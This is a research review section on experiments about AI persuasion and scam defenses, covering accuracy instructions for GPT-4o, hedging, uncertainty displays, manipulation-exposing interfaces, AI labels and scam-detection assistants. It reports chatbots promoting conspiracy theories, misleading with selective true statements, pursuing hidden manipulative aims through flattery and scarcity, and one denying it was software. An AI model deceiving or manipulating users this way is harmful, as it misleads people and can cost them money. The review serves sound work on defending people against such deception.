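Telling a chatbot to use only accurate information made it much worse at persuading people to believe conspiracy theories. This is one of the clearest successes among changes to AI systems, but it only works if whoever runs the system chooses to give that instruction. Attempts to make AI sound less certain have had mixed results, and the most promising warnings shown beside a conversation relied on information that a real product would not have. These experiments measured what people believed and, in some cases, whether they followed the AI, but none measured how much money people lost.

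### Telling the system to be accurate

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. These participants then exchanged up to ten messages with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, instructed to either promote or debunk the theory.

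| Version of the model | Change in belief after promotion | Change in belief after debunking | Accuracy of claims when promoting (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 |

OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. The standard model promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the version without safeguards, and its effect on belief was not significantly smaller. In the first experiment, participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), and their trust in AI rose more. A company that relied on user ratings could therefore mistake deception for good performance.

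On average, the first two versions were as persuasive for falsehood as for truth. In the quiz experiments, the truth had an advantage mainly among people who already felt sure of their answer, and Costello and colleagues had deliberately chosen people who were unsure. However, debunking produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 8% for promotion.

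The instruction to be accurate worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't really promote the theory. It often began by arguing for the theory, then turned against it as it brought in facts, and these conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. In the other 85%, the model did argue for the theory, but its effect was 67% smaller than that of the standard model without the instruction. The three experiments ran separately, so their participants may have differed, but debunking worked about equally well in all three, so it is unlikely that the third group was just harder to persuade.

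The model could still mislead people with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call "paltering". Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in each experiment, promotion raised belief by 8 to 13 points. A fake investment adviser could mislead people the same way by describing only the years when bitcoin rose, and a fact-checker who examined each sentence would find nothing false.

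The researchers also tested a correction by telling everyone in the promotion group that the AI had misled them, then having a second AI rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points and ended 5.8 points lower than before the first conversation. The standard model's effect was also reversible. But this correction came immediately, from the people who had arranged the deception, and the second AI was instructed to address each falsehood. Scam victims rarely get such quick or well-informed help, and some, like the woman who took the FBI's email for a scam, don't believe it when it comes.

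### Criminals write their own instructions

A chatbot's operator usually gives it instructions that the user never sees. An honest company can use these to require accuracy, but a criminal can leave that requirement out or tell the chatbot to lie. Costello and colleagues describe their accuracy instruction as a proof of concept, not a barrier to determined misuse.

A developer could train its model to be accurate whatever the operator says. This would hinder criminals who rent access to the model, but those who download a model can retrain it. Accuracy training would also help less in the early stages of romance-baiting, when the only important lie may be about who is writing. Similarly, moderation tools missed simulated scam chats because the friendly messages contained little to flag.

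With an ordinary assistant, the instruction should help most when the model has the right information but something else pushes it to mislead, such as an order to be persuasive. The instruction can't correct a mistake that the model is unable to recognise. For example, GPT-4 described a credit repair firm that had been fined as reputable, although nobody had told it to promote the firm.

### Making the system admit doubt

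Assistants could sound less certain when they are likely to be wrong, but they often don't. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the problem partly to training, because the people who rate models' answers often prefer confident ones whether or not they are correct. The researchers suggest changing the training rewards so that they no longer favor unwarranted certainty.

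Wording can have a large effect when people have little else to go on. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 92% of answers that began "I'm completely sure it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and between 0% and 8% of those that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

An early experiment suggested that a few words of doubt could also make people more accurate. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. For one group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like".

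People in this group agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time and were right 72.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% and 63.9% for people who saw no hedging. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that hedging cut agreement with wrong answers from about 67% to 52%, while agreement with correct answers stayed at 95% or more. But people who had no AI were right 74.2% of the time, so hedging mostly undid harm the AI had caused. Impersonal wording, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like", had a smaller effect that was not significant in the comparison between groups.

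Seeing hedges on some questions may have made people more careful on all of them. The hedges probably did not work by pointing out errors, because the researchers added them to right and wrong answers alike. People who saw the first-person wording did about equally well on hedged answers (75.7%) and unhedged ones (73.6%). It is unknown whether this caution would last through months of daily use.

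Later experiments have found less benefit. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people similar medical questions, again with half of the AI's answers wrong. The answers came with uncertainty scores instead of verbal hedges. The scores applied to the whole answer, to each step of the AI's reasoning or to individual words, which the display shaded red. None of these displays improved accuracy, which was 62% to 65% with them and 66% without. Shading individual words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The researchers suggest that the displays may have failed because models' uncertainty scores are often too low when their answers are wrong.

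Explaining the reasons for an AI's uncertainty did not help either. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. One group read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, such as a conflict between two documents. Another read an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw only a restatement of the result. The explanation of uncertainty did not change how often people used the verdict, how confident they were in their decisions, or how much they trusted the AI. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints this experiment, so the two publications count as one result.

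People in that study did respond to uncertainty. All three groups saw a percentage for how certain the AI was, and people used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts but 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. Adding the explanation to the percentage made no measurable difference. The researchers had balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be correct than low-certainty ones, so following the percentage didn't help people spot mistakes.

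### What hedging costs

Hedging can make people reject good answers as well as bad ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier work in which hedging made people less confident in AI answers and less likely to accept them, but no more accurate. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject correct ones more often.

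Hedging can also lead readers to discard correct answers, which is easy to miss in experiments where the AI is wrong half the time. Suppose an assistant gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and it hedges 10% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones, or 90 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. If each hedge persuaded one reader in five to discard an answer they would otherwise have used, readers would lose 18 correct answers and avoid 10 wrong ones. That would be worthwhile for decisions about medicines or pensions, where one wrong answer can do far more harm than a missed correct one, but not for recipes. Readers would lose fewer correct answers if they checked hedged answers instead of discarding them.

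A general warning that lowers trust in every AI answer equally doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who received structured information about the risks of using LLMs for health questions trusted LLMs less than people who did not (2.73 against 3.13 out of 5), but they felt no more confident about deciding when to rely on one.

### Labels and sources beside the answer

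A product can also leave the answer unchanged and show extra information beside it. In the largest experiment on this, Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some people also saw a confidence label, a percentage or icons for sources, while others saw only the answer.

These additions had small effects on trust. The largest significant difference between two types of addition was about 0.16 standard deviations, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Learning whether it was correct made a difference of 1.9 standard deviations, which fits the importance of feedback in the quiz experiments. Before they learned the truth, people rated correct answers only slightly more accurate than wrong ones (3.78 against 3.63 out of 5), even though one wrong answer advised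 watering a snake plant every day.

Sources can help if people read them, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. Making sources easier to open may therefore matter as much as providing them. In the fact-checking experiment, where the evidence was one click away in the same window, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links.

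People partly relied on the AI's explanations instead of reading the documents. When the AI gave no real explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 57% when it explained its verdict and 55% when it explained its uncertainty. Relying on an honest explanation saves time, but a deceptive one could keep people from seeing the evidence against it.

### Exposing manipulation during the conversation

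*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that tells users how an AI is trying to manipulate them. The 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing users towards high-risk decisions. It could use tactics such as flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority.

Half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. After the third reply, the others saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface put a tag under each manipulative reply. Users could click to see the relevant words highlighted, the name of the tactic and its hidden aim.

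The warnings greatly reduced the change in belief. People with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the view the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people who saw the warnings. The effect on intended reliance was smaller. The warnings lowered people's plans to act on the advice by about half a standard deviation, compared with 0.85 standard deviations for their opinion of the chatbot's ethics. Nobody had to act on the advice, so the experiment can't show what people would have done. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs.

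Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic to use, and the interface took the tags in these warnings from that plan, which an outsider would not have. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier's labels barely agreed with those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. A company could monitor its own chatbot's plans, but a criminal would have no reason to share their chatbot's plans with the victim.

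Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the results don't show how the interface would affect people who were getting good advice. The opening notice alone might also have made people suspicious of everything that followed. Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags and explanations together, so nobody can tell which had the largest effect.

People who saw the warnings did not always resist manipulation openly, and in about 40% of their messages they just continued the conversation. They challenged what the chatbot said roughly six times as often as they challenged its motives. Smith and colleagues suggest that interfaces should help people leave a manipulative conversation. Their participants had to send seven messages before they could leave.

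### Does it help to know that the speaker is an AI?

People who see an "AI" label learn what they are talking to, but not whether its claims are true. Participants in Costello and colleagues' experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and it still raised their belief in conspiracies. GPT-5 was also very persuasive in the quiz experiments, although nearly everyone guessed that it was an AI. These studies show that knowing is not enough to protect people from false claims, but they can't measure the effect of a label because they didn't compare people who knew with similar people who didn't.

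A label could matter much more when the lie is about who is speaking. Someone who learns that an online girlfriend is software has a reason to doubt everything else she has said. Almost nobody in Gressel and colleagues' week-long trial realized unaided that they were talking to software, so a label might have helped many of them. But the trial didn't test one, and a criminal who wants to pass as human won't add one voluntarily.

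Labels from honest companies can fail too. When Thongbue Wongbandue asked Meta's chatbot whether it was real, its answer contradicted the labels on his screen. Meta ran the chatbot, so it could have required a truthful answer to that question, which would have reached him when he was in doubt.

### AI that helps people spot scams

AI can also help the person a scammer is trying to deceive. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) tested an assistant that reads a chat, estimates how likely it is to be a scam and predicts what a scammer would say next. If the other person then says something similar, the user has a reason to be suspicious.

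The researchers showed 78 people eight conversations, four of them scams. People without help judged 89.6% of the conversations correctly, and people with help 95.2%. Those with help identified more of the scams (97% instead of 88%) and wrongly accused fewer genuine people (6.5% instead of 9%), so the help improved their judgement rather than just making them more suspicious. Sensitivity (d′) rose from about 2.5 to 3.4, whereas the training in Alberts and colleagues' experiment barely changed it.

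However, the researchers set the assistant's scam scores by hand, knowing the right answers, and based its predicted replies on what the scammer actually said next. Anyone who followed the scores would have judged every conversation correctly. The experiment therefore shows that people use good help, but it doesn't show that current AI can provide it.

In a separate test, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-J, an old open model, to imitate scammers, and volunteers tried it on their own past conversations. Its replies fitted 14 of 16 scam conversations, but also 4 of 14 ordinary ones. In those four cases, a user might have begun to suspect an innocent person. A newer model would probably do better, but it would still make some mistakes.

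Nearly all the benefit in the main experiment came from one fake job offer. Only 64% of people recognised it without help, and the assistant raised this by an estimated 23 to 31 percentage points. Without help, 94% to 99% of people recognised the fake official, investment and romance, which left almost no room for improvement. The experiment used single conversations in which the scam was already under way, so it doesn't show how well the assistant would protect someone after weeks of grooming.

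People under 25 were about 22 points less accurate on the job scam than people aged 25 to 44, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as education. They were also much less likely to say the AI's predicted replies had helped. Tan and colleagues blame overconfidence, since young people with the assistant still did better than young people without it. But they didn't measure overconfidence, and only 42 people of all ages had the assistant. Some young people may have relied on the scam score and found the predicted replies unnecessary.

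The age difference is still worth testing in a larger study, because job scams are a particular problem for younger adults, who may not install the help if they dislike it. The experiment measured whether people could recognise a scam, but not whether they would refuse to pay.

### Trusting the warning too much

A warning system can become one more source that people trust without checking. Villavicencio and colleagues found signs of this when they showed people uncertainty information for each step of the AI's reasoning. People clicked on the AI's links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less often. Relying on the AI's uncertainty information instead of outside evidence saved them work but did not make them more accurate.

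One person interviewed by Warren, Eser and colleagues thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified its answer, so they didn't need to check it again. Others thought a percentage described how much of the answer was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. A company that adds a confidence score without explaining it may therefore reassure people about something the score doesn't measure.

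Smith and colleagues warn that an interface like theirs could become a "protective honeypot" that keeps people in a harmful conversation because they feel protected. If a scam continued for weeks, users might also get used to the tags and stop reading them.

A scam checker's most dangerous mistake is calling a scam safe. People in Tan and colleagues' experiment caught 88% of the scams without help. If a real checker caught only 80% and people always followed its verdict, they would miss more scams than they would without it. People who combined its advice with their own judgement could still do better than the checker alone or people without help.

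Scammers could also test their messages on a popular checker until it stopped flagging them. A clean result could then make people less suspicious, as happened to Al Levine after his image search. A safer design might warn about suspicious messages but never declare a stranger genuine, and direct users to a phone number or register that the stranger doesn't control.
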